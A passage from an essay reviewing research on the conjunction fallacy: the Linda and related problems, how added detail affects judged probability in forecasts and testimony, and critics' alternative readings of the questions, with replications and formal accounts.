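In this example, most breakdowns follow an invasion, so the scenario is almost as probable as its ending. But a forecaster who has just thought about how an invasion would affect relations has 40% in mind. Moving the estimate for the scenario even slightly towards that figure raises it above 0.9%.

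People may make this error because they misread the question and report the conditional probability. Tversky and Kahneman tested this with the heart-attack survey by asking 55 students what percentage of the men over 55 had had a heart attack. The average answer was 59%. Students who had made the error on the original question estimated, on average, that 45% of all the men surveyed were both over 55 and had had a heart attack. This is significantly lower than 59%, so they had not all answered the conditional question. They may have used the conditional percentage as an anchor and adjusted down from it, or some may have misread the question while others went wrong in another way. The averages are consistent with either explanation.

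### Running the story forward

The simulation heuristic is a related explanation. Kahneman and Tversky compare mental simulation to a Monte Carlo study, in which a statistician runs a model many times with random inputs and counts how often each result occurs. But people judge how likely an outcome is by how easily their mental model produces it, rather than by counting results. An added cause makes an event seem likelier because it makes it easier to imagine how the event could happen.

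Kahneman and Tversky also say that a scenario is especially satisfying when how it reaches its ending is not immediately obvious. Adding the intermediate steps then makes the ending seem more probable. This applies the condition about obvious motives to whole scenarios. In the Poland example, the anchoring and simulation accounts predict the same result, since an invasion makes a breakdown both more probable and easier to picture. The 1983 experiments do not show which process produced it.

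The 1981 report contains one set of experiments on how people imagine a past event turning out differently. In one story, a Mr Jones dies when a drugged teenager drives a truck into his car at a junction. Some students read that he had taken an unusual route home that day, and others that he had left work early. They then completed the family's thought, "If only...". Among answers to the first version, 33 mentioned a different route and 2 a different departure time, compared with 8 and 16 among answers to the second. Nobody wrote that Mr Jones would have lived if he had reached the junction two or three seconds sooner, although that was equally true. People mostly undid the accident by replacing something unusual with something normal. Kahneman and Tversky call such changes "downhill", after cross-country skiing, because people make them more easily than changes in the other direction.

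If simulations of the future follow the same rule, people will give too much weight to an outcome that has one smooth route and too little to an outcome that could come about in many unlikely ways. A planner, for example, will sensibly expect each step to succeed when imagining it, although the plan as a whole, like the story with ten likely steps, may well fail. Kahneman and Tversky also expected people to favour stories with dramatic turning points over stories of gradual change.

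### Imagining and explaining an outcome

Other experiments test whether imagining an outcome makes it seem more probable. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two. In the first, run before the 1976 American presidential election, 97 undergraduates imagined that either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford had won. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did. In the second, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had been champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but not to predict a better win-loss record. Some participants in both experiments also had to explain the imagined result, which made no further difference. Carroll concluded that an event may seem more likely just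 because it has become easier to imagine.

In *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995), explaining a possible relationship strongly affected students' estimates of it. Hirt and Markman gave students information about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter, including four answers by each man to a test of willingness to take risks. Two of each man's answers were risky and two were cautious, so the evidence favoured no conclusion. Some students then had to explain why risk-takers might make better firefighters, and others why they might make worse ones. Students later estimated the actual correlation between risk-taking and success on a scale from −1 to 1. The average estimate was .65 among those who had explained why risk-takers might be better, −.17 among those who had explained why they might be worse, and .32 among those who had explained nothing.

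The effect disappeared when students explained one relationship and then a different one. Their average estimates fell between .26 and .33, close to those of students who had explained nothing. Students who explained both a positive relationship and the absence of a relationship gave much the same estimates as those who explained both a negative relationship and the absence of a relationship, so they had not merely averaged the two relationships they explained.

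Hirt and Markman found a similar effect using a fictional football match between two schools, Norwood and Medway. Explaining a convincing Medway win made students favour Medway, but explaining both a convincing and a narrow Medway win largely removed the bias. Students who explained both still remembered more facts in Medway's favour, so selective memory cannot fully explain the original effect. Hirt and Markman think that a second explanation prompts people to consider still others. In their third study, this worked only when the alternative seemed plausible.

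Imagining an event repeatedly can also make it seem more plausible. In *Get Real*, Szpunar and Schacter (2013) had 30 students imagine future encounters involving people, places and objects from their own lives. On the final day, the students imagined some encounters once and others four times, then rated the plausibility of each from 1 to 5. Average ratings were higher after four imaginings than after one for both unpleasant encounters (2.77 versus 2.27) and pleasant ones (2.81 versus 2.47), but neutral encounters showed no reliable difference. Students whose plausibility ratings rose more also reported larger increases in detail, ease and emotional arousal, even though they had been told to imagine each event as before, without adding details. These correlations come from a small group and do not show that the extra detail caused the rise in plausibility.

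These experiments show that people can come to expect an outcome more strongly without receiving any new evidence for it. A written scenario may have the same effect by describing what readers would otherwise have to imagine. The results don't violate the conjunction rule, because participants judged only the outcome, not the outcome together with a cause. People can also reasonably change their minds after thinking about something.

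### Details that make a story less plausible

Extra detail does not always make an event seem likelier. Bill, a dull accountant, seems likely to be bored by music. Yet Tversky and Kahneman report that people correctly judged "bored by music and plays jazz for a hobby" to be less probable than either part. The two parts nearly contradict each other.

Milder conflicts also affect judgements of probability. People think a student is more likely to be in the top half of the class in both mathematics and physics, or in the bottom half in both, than in the top half in one and the bottom half in the other. This is also sensible, since students who are good at one subject tend to be good at the other. A formula that predicts the judged probability of a conjunction therefore has to include how well the parts go together, as well as the judged probability of each part.

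One odd detail can make a long and otherwise convincing account hard to believe. Vrij, Deeb and colleagues (2021), in *Plausibility*, describe a businessman in one of their experiments who pretended he would fly from Tokyo to Barcelona for a weekend break. He named the sights he would visit, mentioned difficulties in planning the trip and could show a hotel reservation. But his stay would last less than 48 hours, and few people fly that far for so short a holiday.

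In *Narrative Plausibility*, Canter, Grieve and colleagues (2003) measured how small changes to a story affect its plausibility. In one study, 60 people in Liverpool each read two versions of a homicide suspect's statement about a fight and rated them on a scale from 10 to 100. A version that told events in the usual order scored 71.6. Adding the remark "I know the trouble you can get into from fights I've had before" reduced the score to 62.0, scrambling the order reduced it to 61.7, and making both changes reduced it to 45.3. In an earlier version of the statement, however, the scrambled account had scored higher than the ordered one. Canter and colleagues suspect that the scrambled account's new first sentence happened to work as a summary.

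The score combined ratings of "plausible" with nine others, including "coherent", "logical" and "honest", so it cannot show whether people were judging how probable the events were or how good the story was. The effect of order is still informative, because rearranging the sentences changes how well a story reads without changing what it claims.

People may also dislike explanations with too many causes. *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* reports experiments in which people judged a simpler explanation more probable unless they had clear information to the contrary. Participants in those experiments chose between explanations, whereas the forecasters in Istanbul judged an outcome with or without a cause. Adding one well-chosen cause may therefore make a story seem likelier, even if adding several would make it seem less likely.

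### When a detail is evidence

A witness's details are different from a forecaster's, because a witness who was there has seen things that other people would have to invent. Suppose that in 200 separate trials, a witness says that the defendant stole a bag. In 100 trials the witness saw it happen. In the other 100 the witness is lying or mistaken, and the defendant is innocent. Suppose also that people who saw the theft more often give a detailed account:

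| | Detailed account | Sparse account |
|---|---|---|
| Witness saw the theft | 60 | 40 |
| Witness is lying or mistaken | 30 | 70 |
| Probability that the defendant is guilty | 60/90 = 67% | 40/110 = 36% |

A juror who hears a detailed account is right to be more confident that the defendant took the bag, though the details may still be wrong. If 45 of the 60 truthful and detailed witnesses get every detail right, the whole account is true in 45 of 90 cases, or 50%. That is less than the 67% probability that the defendant took the bag, as the conjunction rule requires, but more than the 36% probability after a bare accusation. So a juror may rightly find a whole detailed story more probable than a juror in another courtroom finds a bare accusation. The conjunction rule still holds, because it applies only to statements judged on the same evidence, and these jurors have heard different evidence.

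Research on lying gives some support to the assumption in the table. According to *Verbal Deception and the Model Statement as a Lie Detection Tool*, truthful people tend to "tell it all", while liars keep their stories simple and leave out anything incriminating. Vrij and colleagues reanalysed five experiments in which a total of 885 participants described real or invented trips, losses and other events. Truthful accounts contained significantly more details in four of the experiments. In all five, they contained more complications, such as a hotel room that was too hot because the air conditioning had failed. Raters also judged the true accounts more plausible, and this difference was larger than the difference in detail.

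People do not seem to make good use of this information on their own. *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (Verschuere, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports nine studies. Participants who could use any clue did no better than chance at telling truth from lies. They did better when they had to rely only on the amount of detail, which the University of Amsterdam (2023) describes as mentions of places, people, times and locations. The improvement was modest. *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"* reports that in two of the studies, people who used detail alone were right 59% and 66% of the time, compared with 54% and 59% for people who used several clues.

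Detail is also easy to fake with preparation. According to *Separating the Wheat From the Chaff*, a review of methods for detecting deception in court, the difference in detail between true and false accounts may disappear when liars are highly motivated and have rehearsed. *How researchers can make verbal lie detection more attractive for practitioners* describes the total number of details as the most diagnostic verbal clue, but unsuitable for practical use, partly because investigators often have no time to transcribe an interview and count them.

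### Jurors and trivial details

Honest witnesses can still be wrong, and jurors also use detail to judge a witness's memory. In two experiments reported in *Degree of Detail of Eyewitness Testimony and Mock Juror Judgments* (Bell and Loftus, 1988), people read conflicting testimony from the two sides about a road accident or a robbery and murder. More detailed testimony affected both how credible they found the witnesses and how they judged negligence or guilt. Some participants explained that a witness who gave more detail must remember the offender better.

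In *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?*, Bell summarises a further study that the pair published in 1989. Mock jurors heard a defence witness say that the culprit had dropped either "a few store items" or a box of Milk Duds and a can of Diet Pepsi. In one version of the case, the prosecution witness admitted that she could not remember the items. In that version, 6% of the jurors voted to convict when the defence witness had named the items, and 47% did when the witness had not. When nobody asked the prosecution witness about the items, the detail had no significant effect. The sweets and the drink have nothing to do with guilt, so the jurors seem to have been comparing the two witnesses' memories.

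That comparison may mislead them. Bell cites a 1981 experiment in which people who correctly identified a culprit remembered peripheral details less well than those who did not. The effect of detail is also inconsistent. Four later studies found no significant effect of minor details on how honest a witness seemed. In *Memory judgements* (2018), people judged detailed accounts more reliable than vague ones, but not more believable.

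### From testimony to forecasts

A lawyer's theory of a case can combine details from witnesses with guesses. Tversky and Kahneman compare a lawyer who guesses at an unknown motive or method to a political analyst who adds plausible causes and typical consequences to a scenario. Both make the story better without making it more probable. Such additions can still be useful, for instance to show that an outcome is possible or to suggest to a jury how someone other than the defendant might have committed the crime.

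Nobody has yet observed the event a forecast describes, so the forecast's details come from what the forecaster knows about the present and from imagination. At most, these details suggest that the forecaster understands the subject. That could be a reason to trust one forecaster more than another, but it is not a reason to think a detailed forecast more probable than the same forecast without the added details.

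The forecasting errors may therefore come from a habit carried over from testimony. Most of the stories people hear are about things that have already happened, and in those stories detail can be a weak sign of truth. Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg also argue, in *Inference From Explanation*, that someone who hears "E because C" learns much more from the explanation than that both things happened. A forecaster in Istanbul might likewise have supposed that the question mentioned Poland for a good reason.

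The heart-attack problem is evidence against this as a general explanation. Nobody in the problem claims that Mr F. is over 55, so the detail can't reveal a speaker's knowledge. The two cases also depend on different kinds of detail. A can of Diet Pepsi can make a witness more convincing although it explains nothing about the crime, whereas moving the age from Mr F. to Mr G. halved the error rate by removing the connection with the heart attack. If people were responding to detail as such, Mr G.'s age should have produced nearly as many errors.

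The habit may still contribute when a forecast reads like a report from someone well informed. None of these studies had people judge the same story both as testimony and as a forecast. An experiment could do this with two versions of the story, one with an added cause and the other with an added irrelevant detail. If the habit carries over to forecasts, the irrelevant detail should make the forecast seem more probable too.

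## Is the answer a mistake or a different reading of the question?

Many critics accept the figures for the Linda problem but deny that they show an error. The charge of error rests on four premises:

1. Respondents take "Linda is a bank teller" to include feminist bank tellers.
2. They take "and" to mean that both parts are true.
3. They take "probable" in a sense that the conjunction rule covers.
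4. They still rank the conjunction higher.

A respondent has broken the rule if all four are true of them, but one who read "bank teller", "and" or "probable" differently may have given a sensible answer to a different question.

Tversky and Kahneman call a judgement a fallacy only if most people who make it would agree, once someone explains the problem, that they made a real error and not just a verbal slip, and that they should have known the answer or how to find it. In an earlier study, most people thought a description more likely to fit a physical education teacher than a teacher. Tversky and Kahneman could not tell whether this was a fallacy, because people may use "teacher" in a sense that leaves out physical education, much as "animal" often leaves out insects. In their interviews about the Linda problem, most students without statistical training did not try to defend their answers,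 but one accepted the conjunction rule and then said, "I thought you only asked for my opinion." The student may have been making an excuse, or may have answered a different question.

### Does "bank teller" include feminists?

A waiter who offers "coffee or coffee with milk" means black coffee by the first option. Readers who see "bank teller" next to "bank teller and active feminist" may likewise take the first option to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. The two options then don't overlap, so judging the second more probable breaks no rule of probability.

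Even on this reading, the usual answer may be wrong. *Debating the conjunction fallacy* (Collins, 2019) quotes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that most bank tellers, including those who went to anti-nuclear demonstrations in college, are probably not active feminists. But that is a guess, and a respondent could reasonably disagree.

Tversky and Kahneman tried to remove the contrast between the options by asking 119 students to rate the probability of each statement from 1 to 9. People can sensibly rate both a broad statement and a narrower one, so the students had no reason to reinterpret "bank teller". The average ratings were 3.5 for "bank teller" and 5.6 for the conjunction, and 82% of the students rated the conjunction higher. For another 75 students, they added "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" to the broader statement. The error rate fell to 57%, and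 only 16% rated the conjunction lower. The narrow reading may therefore account for about three in ten of the original errors.

The new wording may have caused its own misunderstanding. When separate groups rated the statements, the averages were 3.3 for "bank teller", 3.9 for "bank teller whether or not she is active" and 4.5 for the conjunction. The first two statements are true in the same cases, so their ratings should have been equal. Tversky and Kahneman suspect that many students took "whether or not" as a hint that Linda leans towards feminism.

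*The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited* (Hertwig and Gigerenzer, 1999) reviews other attempts to block the narrow reading, which gave very different results. Macdonald and Gilhooly wrote that Linda "may or may not be" a feminist and asked what would be true of her in ten years, and errors fell from 75% to 21%. Morier and Borgida added "a bank teller who is not a feminist" to the list, which should stop people from reading the plain statement that way. Errors barely changed for Linda (80% and 77%) but fell from 77% to 49% for Bill, the accountant. Dulany and Hilton asked 61 people afterwards how they had understood "bank teller". Of the 32 who had made the error, 16 chose the broad reading, so by this standard only 26% of the 61 had broken the rule. But people who have just ranked the conjunction higher have a motive to choose a reading that justifies their answer.

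*What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?*, a review of more than thirty years of research, describes two later studies that added an option of the form "A and not B" to "A" and "A and B". Errors were less common than in the original studies but still prevalent.

A study of doctors gives the best evidence that people can make the error even when they read the shorter statement as including cases where the added detail is also true. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 internists problems about patients. In one, a 55-year-old woman had a blood clot in the lung ten days after gall bladder surgery, and the doctors ranked six possibilities by how likely she was to experience them. One was partial paralysis, which is very unusual in such cases. Another was partial paralysis with shortness of breath, a typical symptom. On average across five such problems, 91% of answers ranked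 the combination above the unusual symptom.

The instructions reminded the doctors that a patient could have more than one of the conditions. At the end, the researchers asked 62 of the doctors whether they had taken each symptom to be the patient's only one or one among others, and 60 said one among others. A further 24 physicians discussed their own errors as a group, and most seemed surprised and dismayed. None defended their answers, although some mentioned "the nature of clinical experience". Their reaction fits Tversky and Kahneman's definition of a fallacy much better than the student's remark about opinions does.

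### Does "and" mean that both are true?

"And" does not always narrow a description. "Tom invited friends and colleagues to his party" means he invited people from both groups, not only colleagues who are also his friends. In other sentences, "and" suggests that one event led to another. A respondent might also read "A and B" as "A, if B" and so estimate a conditional probability.

Tversky and Kahneman checked for such readings with a problem about tennis. In October 1980, after Björn Borg had won his fifth Wimbledon title, they asked 93 people to suppose that he reached the 1981 final and to rank four outcomes. "Borg will lose the first set but win the match" had an average rank of 2.2, ahead of "Borg will lose the first set" at 2.7. Seventy-two percent of the respondents ranked the conjunction higher, presumably because winning the match suited such a strong player.

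The researchers then showed 56 other students possible results, written as strings of won and lost sets, and asked which results fit each statement. For example, LWWLW means that Borg loses the first and fourth sets and wins the other three. Almost all of these students counted a result as "lose the first set but win the match" only if both parts were true. They also counted matches that Borg won after losing the first set as "lose the first set", so they had not read that statement as "lose the first set and the match". The check is reassuring but indirect, because these students had not done the ranking, and sorting results one by one may encourage a more literal reading.

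The tennis problem is also evidence against the idea that people report how likely the evidence is under each option, such as how likely a feminist bank teller is to fit Linda's sketch. In Borg's case, they would have to judge how likely he is to reach the final given how the final ends, which makes no sense.

Hertwig, Benz and Krauss revived the objection in 2008, arguing that people who seem to commit the fallacy may be drawing reasonable inferences about the ambiguous word "and". Tentori and Crupi (2012) used the same procedure to check how people understood "and" in two new experiments, and their results contradicted those of Hertwig and colleagues. In *A Different Conjunction Fallacy*, Bonini, Tentori and Osherson offered bets with the reminder that "both events must happen for you to win the money". They also worded the single event to discourage people from reading it as ruling out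 the other event, but participants still often violated the conjunction rule.

### What does "probable" mean?

The objection about "probable" is the most serious, because it does not depend on how anyone reads the two statements. Hertwig and Gigerenzer point out that dictionaries give "probable" and "likely" many nonmathematical senses, including "plausible" and "credible", and argue that the Linda problem encourages such a reading. According to the philosopher Paul Grice, listeners assume that what a speaker tells them is relevant. If "probable" has its mathematical sense, nobody needs Linda's sketch to choose between the two statements. Respondents who assume that the sketch matters will therefore look for a sense of "probable" that makes it useful.

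Hertwig and Gigerenzer tested this with 18 students in Munich, 15 of whom made the error. The students then had to explain the question to an imaginary person who did not know the German word for "probability". Only 7 of their 39 paraphrases were mathematical, such as "frequency" or "certainty". Of the 15 students who made the error, 12 gave no mathematical paraphrase.

These results only partly weaken the case that the answer is a mistake. The most common paraphrase was "possibility", but a feminist bank teller cannot be more possible than a bank teller, so that reading does not excuse the answer. Readings such as "plausible story" might excuse it, but the paraphrases do not show how many students were using one when they ranked the statements.

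In another experiment, Hertwig and Gigerenzer first asked students how typical Linda was of each group, so the sketch had already served a purpose before the question about probability. Errors fell from 88% to 59%, and from 82% to 27% among students who thought aloud. Hertwig and Gigerenzer could not explain why thinking aloud made such a difference. Of the 16 students in that last group who ordered the probabilities correctly, only 5 mentioned that one class includes the other, while 7 thought that there were no feminist bank tellers. The fall in errors also fits the theory that people substitute resemblance for probability, since someone who has just answered a question about resemblance is more likely to notice that the next question is different.

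Bets avoid the word "probable", because a person who wants to win should choose the statement more likely to be true. Tversky and Kahneman asked 60 students which statement about Linda they would bet on for a chance to win $10, and 56% chose the conjunction. Hertwig and Gigerenzer see the drop from the usual 80–90% as support for their view, but most of these students still made the worse bet.

Later results are mixed. *On the reality of the conjunction fallacy* (Sides, Osherson and colleagues, 2002) found the error as often with betting instructions as without them. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on the interpretation* (2018) reports that Charness and colleagues reduced the error from 58% to 33% by paying for correct answers. Paying people can also make them think harder about a question they already understood, so a fall in errors does not prove that they had misread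 it.

Tversky and Kahneman ran another betting study, without a personality sketch, the word "probable" or the word "and". They described a die with four green faces and two red ones, which someone would roll 20 times. Students chose one of three sequences and would win $25 if it appeared on successive rolls:

1. RGRRR
2. GRGRRR
3. GRRRRR

Sequence 2 is sequence 1 with an extra green at the front, so it can never appear without sequence 1. At any given starting point, the probability is 0.82% for sequence 1 and 0.55% for sequence 2. But green is the more common colour, so the extra green makes sequence 2 look more typical of the die, and 88% of a separate group of 50 ranked it the most representative. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% bet on sequence 2, and 62% of those who made a hypothetical choice also chose it.

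In reply, Hertwig and Gigerenzer cite Macdonald's suggestion that people bet on the numbers of reds and greens and ignored their order. If so, sequence 2 is the better bet, because the probability of four reds and two greens in six rolls is 8.2%, while that of four reds and one green in five rolls is 4.1%. The instructions do not favour this reading, since people were asked to choose a sequence on successive rolls. Tversky and Kahneman also showed 88 other students an argument for each sequence, and 76% accepted the argument for sequence 1, that sequence 2 cannot occur without it, so most people could evidently understand the bet as intended. Interviews suggested that few of those who had to choose a sequence noticed that one contained the other, so many of the losing bets were probably oversights rather than deliberate rejections of the rule.

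Hertwig and Gigerenzer predicted fewer errors in problems without a character sketch that the mathematical reading of "probable" would make irrelevant. They found error rates of 63% for the heart-attack problem and 58% for an updated tennis problem about Boris Becker, compared with 88% for Linda. The difference supports their account of the Linda problem, but most people still made the error in the other two problems, where that account does least to explain it.

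### The 2001 collaboration and its replication

Hertwig and Gigerenzer also found that errors nearly disappeared when they asked how many women fit each description, so Hertwig doubted that the effect would occur with this kind of question. Kahneman disagreed. In 2001 Hertwig and Kahneman published an adversarial collaboration, a study that opponents design together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Participants read a sketch and estimated how many of 100 people like the person described belonged to a certain group. Different participants judged the conjunction and the less likely of its two parts, so the tests were indirect.

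One sketch described Linda, and the other described James, the son of a musician and a painter, who was a rebellious youth, dropped out of college and travelled to Asia to learn crafts. The unlikely group was bank tellers for Linda and Republicans for James. Hertwig thought some people might read "bank tellers and feminists" as everyone in either group, so the researchers also tried "bank tellers and are feminists", which is hard to read that way.

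Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the study online with 1,032 participants. The table gives the average estimates out of 100 from all four experiments.

| | 2001, experiment 1 | 2001, experiment 2 | 2001, experiment 3 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linda: bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 | 9.9 |
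| Linda: bank tellers and feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 | 18.8 |
| Linda: bank tellers and are feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 | 19.6 |
| James: Republicans | 28.9 | 19.8 | 12.7 | 18.4 |
| James: Republicans and artists | 33.1 | 42.7 | 22.9 | 15.2 |
| James: Republicans and are artists | 32.0 | 20.0 | 21.4 | 15.6 |

Experiment 2 in 2001 supported Hertwig, because the wording "and are" removed the effect for both sketches. It was the only one of the three experiments without filler items, which encourage people to compare descriptions. The replication had no fillers either, but its results for Linda supported Kahneman. People gave both versions of the conjunction higher estimates than "bank tellers", by about half a standard deviation, and their estimates for the two versions did not differ.

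The "and are" wording matters because a few misreadings could have produced the whole effect. The average estimate for feminists was 58.4, so anyone who counted everyone in either group should have given at least that number. If about a fifth of participants had done this, and the rest had given the conjunction the same 9.9 as "bank tellers", the average would have been close to the observed 18.8. If misreadings were the cause, however, the "and are" wording should have lowered the estimates, and it did not.

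For James, participants gave slightly lower estimates for the conjunctions than for "Republicans", but the differences were not significant. Chandrashekar and colleagues suggest that his sketch matches an artist less well than Linda's matches a feminist. Participants estimated that 36.2 of 100 people like James were artists, and that 58.4 of 100 people like Linda were feminists. They also thought Republicans were more common among people like James than bank tellers were among people like Linda. This explanation fits the representativeness account, but the researchers offered it after seeing the result. The replication does establish that the effect depends on the sketch, and that asking about numbers does not always remove it.

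The estimates were rough. Participants put bank tellers at 8.6% of Americans, 21.5% of American women and 9.9% of American men, although the figure for all Americans must lie between those for women and men.

### Does the rule bind someone who can learn?

Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2018), in *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy*, accept that respondents understand the words but argue that the conjunction rule seldom applies to their judgements. Most events, unlike rolls of a fair die, teach people something about what to expect next. Someone who hears that Linda works in a bank may conclude that she has become more conservative, and has to revise their whole picture of her. Hearing that she is still a feminist makes the bank job less surprising. Maguire and colleagues propose that in such cases people judge an event more likely the less it would surprise them.

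Maguire and colleagues measure surprise by how far a short description can compress an outcome. Recording 20 coin tosses one by one takes 20 bits, but if they are all heads, a short instruction to print 20 heads is enough. HHHH looks more like a pattern than HHHHTT, so it is more surprising, even though every run that begins HHHHTT also begins HHHH. They prove that for any model of independent events, some unsurprising combination of events contains a surprising part. "Subjective likelihood", as they define it, therefore breaks the conjunction rule.

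The theorem is about surprise, and it does not follow that probability breaks the conjunction rule when people can learn. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed. The probability of four heads is (1/2 × 1/16) + (1/2 × 1), or about 53%. The probability of four heads followed by two tails is 1/2 × 1/64, or about 0.8%, because the two-headed coin cannot produce tails. An observer would learn a great deal about the coin from four heads, and the rule still holds. The rule does not require independent outcomes, although Maguire and colleagues say that classical probability assumes them. It compares the probabilities of two statements given what a person believes now, whatever that person may learn later.

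Tversky and Kahneman had already considered surprise in 1983. It is more surprising to hear that a champion lost the first set than that she lost the first set but won the match, but they wrote that it would be absurd to bet on the less surprising outcome. Maguire and colleagues answer that people don't bet against someone who may know more than they do, and the experimenters might be friends of Linda's. That is a good reason to refuse a wager at odds set by an informed opponent, but not to prefer the conjunction when both bets are free and offer the same prize. The bet on "bank teller" wins whenever the bet on the conjunction does, whatever the experimenter knows.

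The argument does not fit the doctors well either. Maguire and colleagues describe them as trainees who expected to learn from the question, but 66 of the 103 were internists with the right to admit patients to a Boston hospital. The other 37 were taking a postgraduate course.

In one of two experiments with computer science students, Maguire and colleagues found that 64% of those who read a short description of Linda chose the conjunction, compared with 39% of those who read that a filter on a social media database had returned a single record, with the name "Linda" and the same details. The second version removes the chance to learn about a real person, but it also turns Linda into one record among many and "and" into a term in a database query. Either change could make it easier to see that one class includes the other. When questioned, some of the students who still chose the conjunction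 said they had looked for the closest match to the person, which is almost what judging by representativeness means.

In the other experiment, 157 students bet 30 times on two rolls of a simulated die with four green faces and two red ones. They could bet that the second roll would be red (probability 1/3) or that the first would be green and the second red (probability 2/9). The share who chose the conjunction fell from 61% on the first round to 29% on the last. Maguire and colleagues infer that the first choices were reasonable while there was still something to learn. But the simple bet wins whenever the conjunction does, even if the die is biased, so nothing the students learned could have made the conjunction the better choice. Some may have started with the narrow reading, taking "red second" to mean red on both rolls, until they saw the simple bet win after a green. Others may have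 corrected an ordinary mistake. Maguire and colleagues call the experiments "mere sketches" and accept that other explanations could fit the results.

### Good guesses

Another defence is that people answer with a good guess instead of the most probable statement. A forecast that inflation will be between 6% and 9% is less likely to be right than a forecast of 3% to 12%, but it may be more useful. Tversky and Kahneman, who gave this example themselves, suggested that a speaker who is unsure of the facts should choose the message with the highest expected value, which is its information value if true multiplied by the probability that it is true. If someone asks what you think Linda is up to these days, "she's a feminist bank teller" may be a better reply than "she's a bank teller", because it is much more informative and only slightly more likely to be wrong.

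*Good Guesses* (Dorst and Mandelkern, 2021) turns this idea into a formal theory. In one example, a student, Latif, is choosing between four law schools. Judging by past applicants, the probabilities are 38% for Yale, 30% for Harvard, 20% for Stanford and 12% for NYU. "Yale" is a natural guess, although "not Yale" has a probability of 62%. A more cautious person might guess "Yale, Harvard or Stanford". *Good guesses* (Dorst, 2022) explains that neither person is making a mistake, because they differ only in how much weight they give to being right and being specific.

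The theory scores a guess as follows:

value of a guess = P(guess) × J^(share of the possible answers that it rules out)

J is a number that expresses how much the guesser cares about being specific. If J is 1, only probability counts. For Linda there are four possible answers, since she may or may not be a feminist and may or may not be a bank teller. "Feminist bank teller" rules out three of the four and "bank teller" rules out two. The conjunction is therefore the better guess when

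P(feminist and teller) × J^(3/4) > P(teller) × J^(1/2)

which is the same as

P(feminist given teller) > 1 / J^(1/4)

In the imaginary city of 100,000 women, 22 bank tellers fit Linda's sketch and 20 of them are feminists. A bank teller who fits the sketch therefore has a 20/22, or 0.91, probability of being a feminist, so any J above about 1.46 makes the conjunction the better guess. With J at 2, the conjunction scores 0.034 and "bank teller" scores 0.031, although their probabilities are 0.020 and 0.022. Neither would be anyone's first guess about Linda, because "a feminist who isn't a bank teller" is just as specific and far more probable. The theory explains only how people rank the answers they are given.

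In *Good Guesses as Accuracy-Specificity Tradeoffs*, Skipper accepts the general idea but argues that this formula breaks some plausible rules for good guesses, and proposes another. The more basic question is whether people who rank statements by probability are guessing at all. Tversky and Kahneman thought it unlikely that their respondents had taken an instruction to rank by probability to mean ranking by information value. They also noted that the error occurs in bets and numerical estimates. A $10 bet pays no more for a specific answer, and someone estimating a percentage gains nothing by making it too high.

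They accepted that a preference for informative statements could act as an anchor, as resemblance may, and make the rule harder to see. Dorst and Mandelkern similarly say that ranking the conjunction higher is often not a mistake, depending on the wording, and that when it is a mistake, it is an understandable one. The theory of guessing may therefore explain why people choose the wrong bet, but the choice is still a mistake.

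### What indirect tests add

Most of the rereadings depend on seeing the two statements together. Someone who sees only "Linda is a bank teller" has no reason to read it as excluding feminists. Yet when separate groups each judged one of the statements against the same five fillers, the conjunction still ranked higher than the plain statement. The doctors' average ranks were also nearly the same in the direct tests as in the indirect ones, where no doctor saw both the combination of symptoms and the unusual symptom alone in the same problem. In the indirect tests, the combination had an average rank of 2.8 and the unusual symptom 4.3.

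Hertwig and Gigerenzer reply that "probable" is just as ambiguous when people see only one statement. They also cite Varey, Mellers and Birnbaum's warning that comparisons between groups can mislead, because each item makes people think of different things to compare it with. The warning is fair, and the common fillers only partly address it. The ambiguity of "probable" cannot explain the 2021 result for Linda, because that question asked for a number of people. A different reading of "and" also cannot explain why students gave a higher probability to an earthquake causing a flood than to a flood, because the earthquake version does not join the two events with "and".

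Indirect tests can show that people's estimates are inconsistent, but not that people would defend them. Hertwig and Gigerenzer repeated the problem about seven-letter words in both forms. Separate groups estimated that 2,000 words of a novel would include 425 seven-letter words ending in "-ing" and 212 with "n" as their sixth letter. Both estimates can't be right, because every word of the first kind is also of the second. A group that saw both descriptions together gave averages of 282 and 457, and only 8 of its 31 members gave the higher estimate for "-ing". Most people avoided the error when they could compare the two classes of words, whereas most people made it in the original Linda problem even when they could compare the two descriptions.

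## Confirmation, coherence and relevance as rival explanations

People who choose "feminist bank teller" may be correctly judging something other than probability and then reporting it as a probability. They could be judging representativeness, but critics find that idea vague. Some philosophers and psychologists have therefore proposed precisely defined alternatives, such as how strongly the evidence supports a statement or how well a set of statements fits together.

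### Evidence that raises a probability

Evidence confirms a hypothesis, in the technical sense, if it makes the hypothesis more probable than it was before. The simplest measure of inductive confirmation is a subtraction:

confirmation of h by e = P(h given e) − P(h)

In the imaginary city of 100,000 women, Linda's sketch raises the probability of "bank teller" by .002, from .020 to .022. It raises the probability of "feminist bank teller" by .018, from .002 to .020. The sketch therefore confirms the conjunction nine times as strongly as it confirms the part, although the conjunction is still less probable. This is due to the added detail, since among bank tellers the sketch raises the probability of being a feminist from .10 to .91.

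The conjunction also ranks first if we divide the two probabilities instead of subtracting them, or if we use the logarithm that Tenenbaum and Griffiths use to define representativeness. In a doctoral thesis from Trento, *Sulle determinanti della fallacia della congiunzione*, Russo (2010) explains that the choice of measure often doesn't matter. If a sketch gives no support to "bank teller" but makes it more probable that a bank teller is a feminist, the conjunction ranks first on all the main measures.

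According to the confirmation account, when people are asked how probable a hypothesis is, they instead report how strongly the evidence supports it. This usually does little harm. When symptoms strongly support a diagnosis, the diagnosis is usually probable too, so a doctor who confuses support with probability will seldom go wrong.

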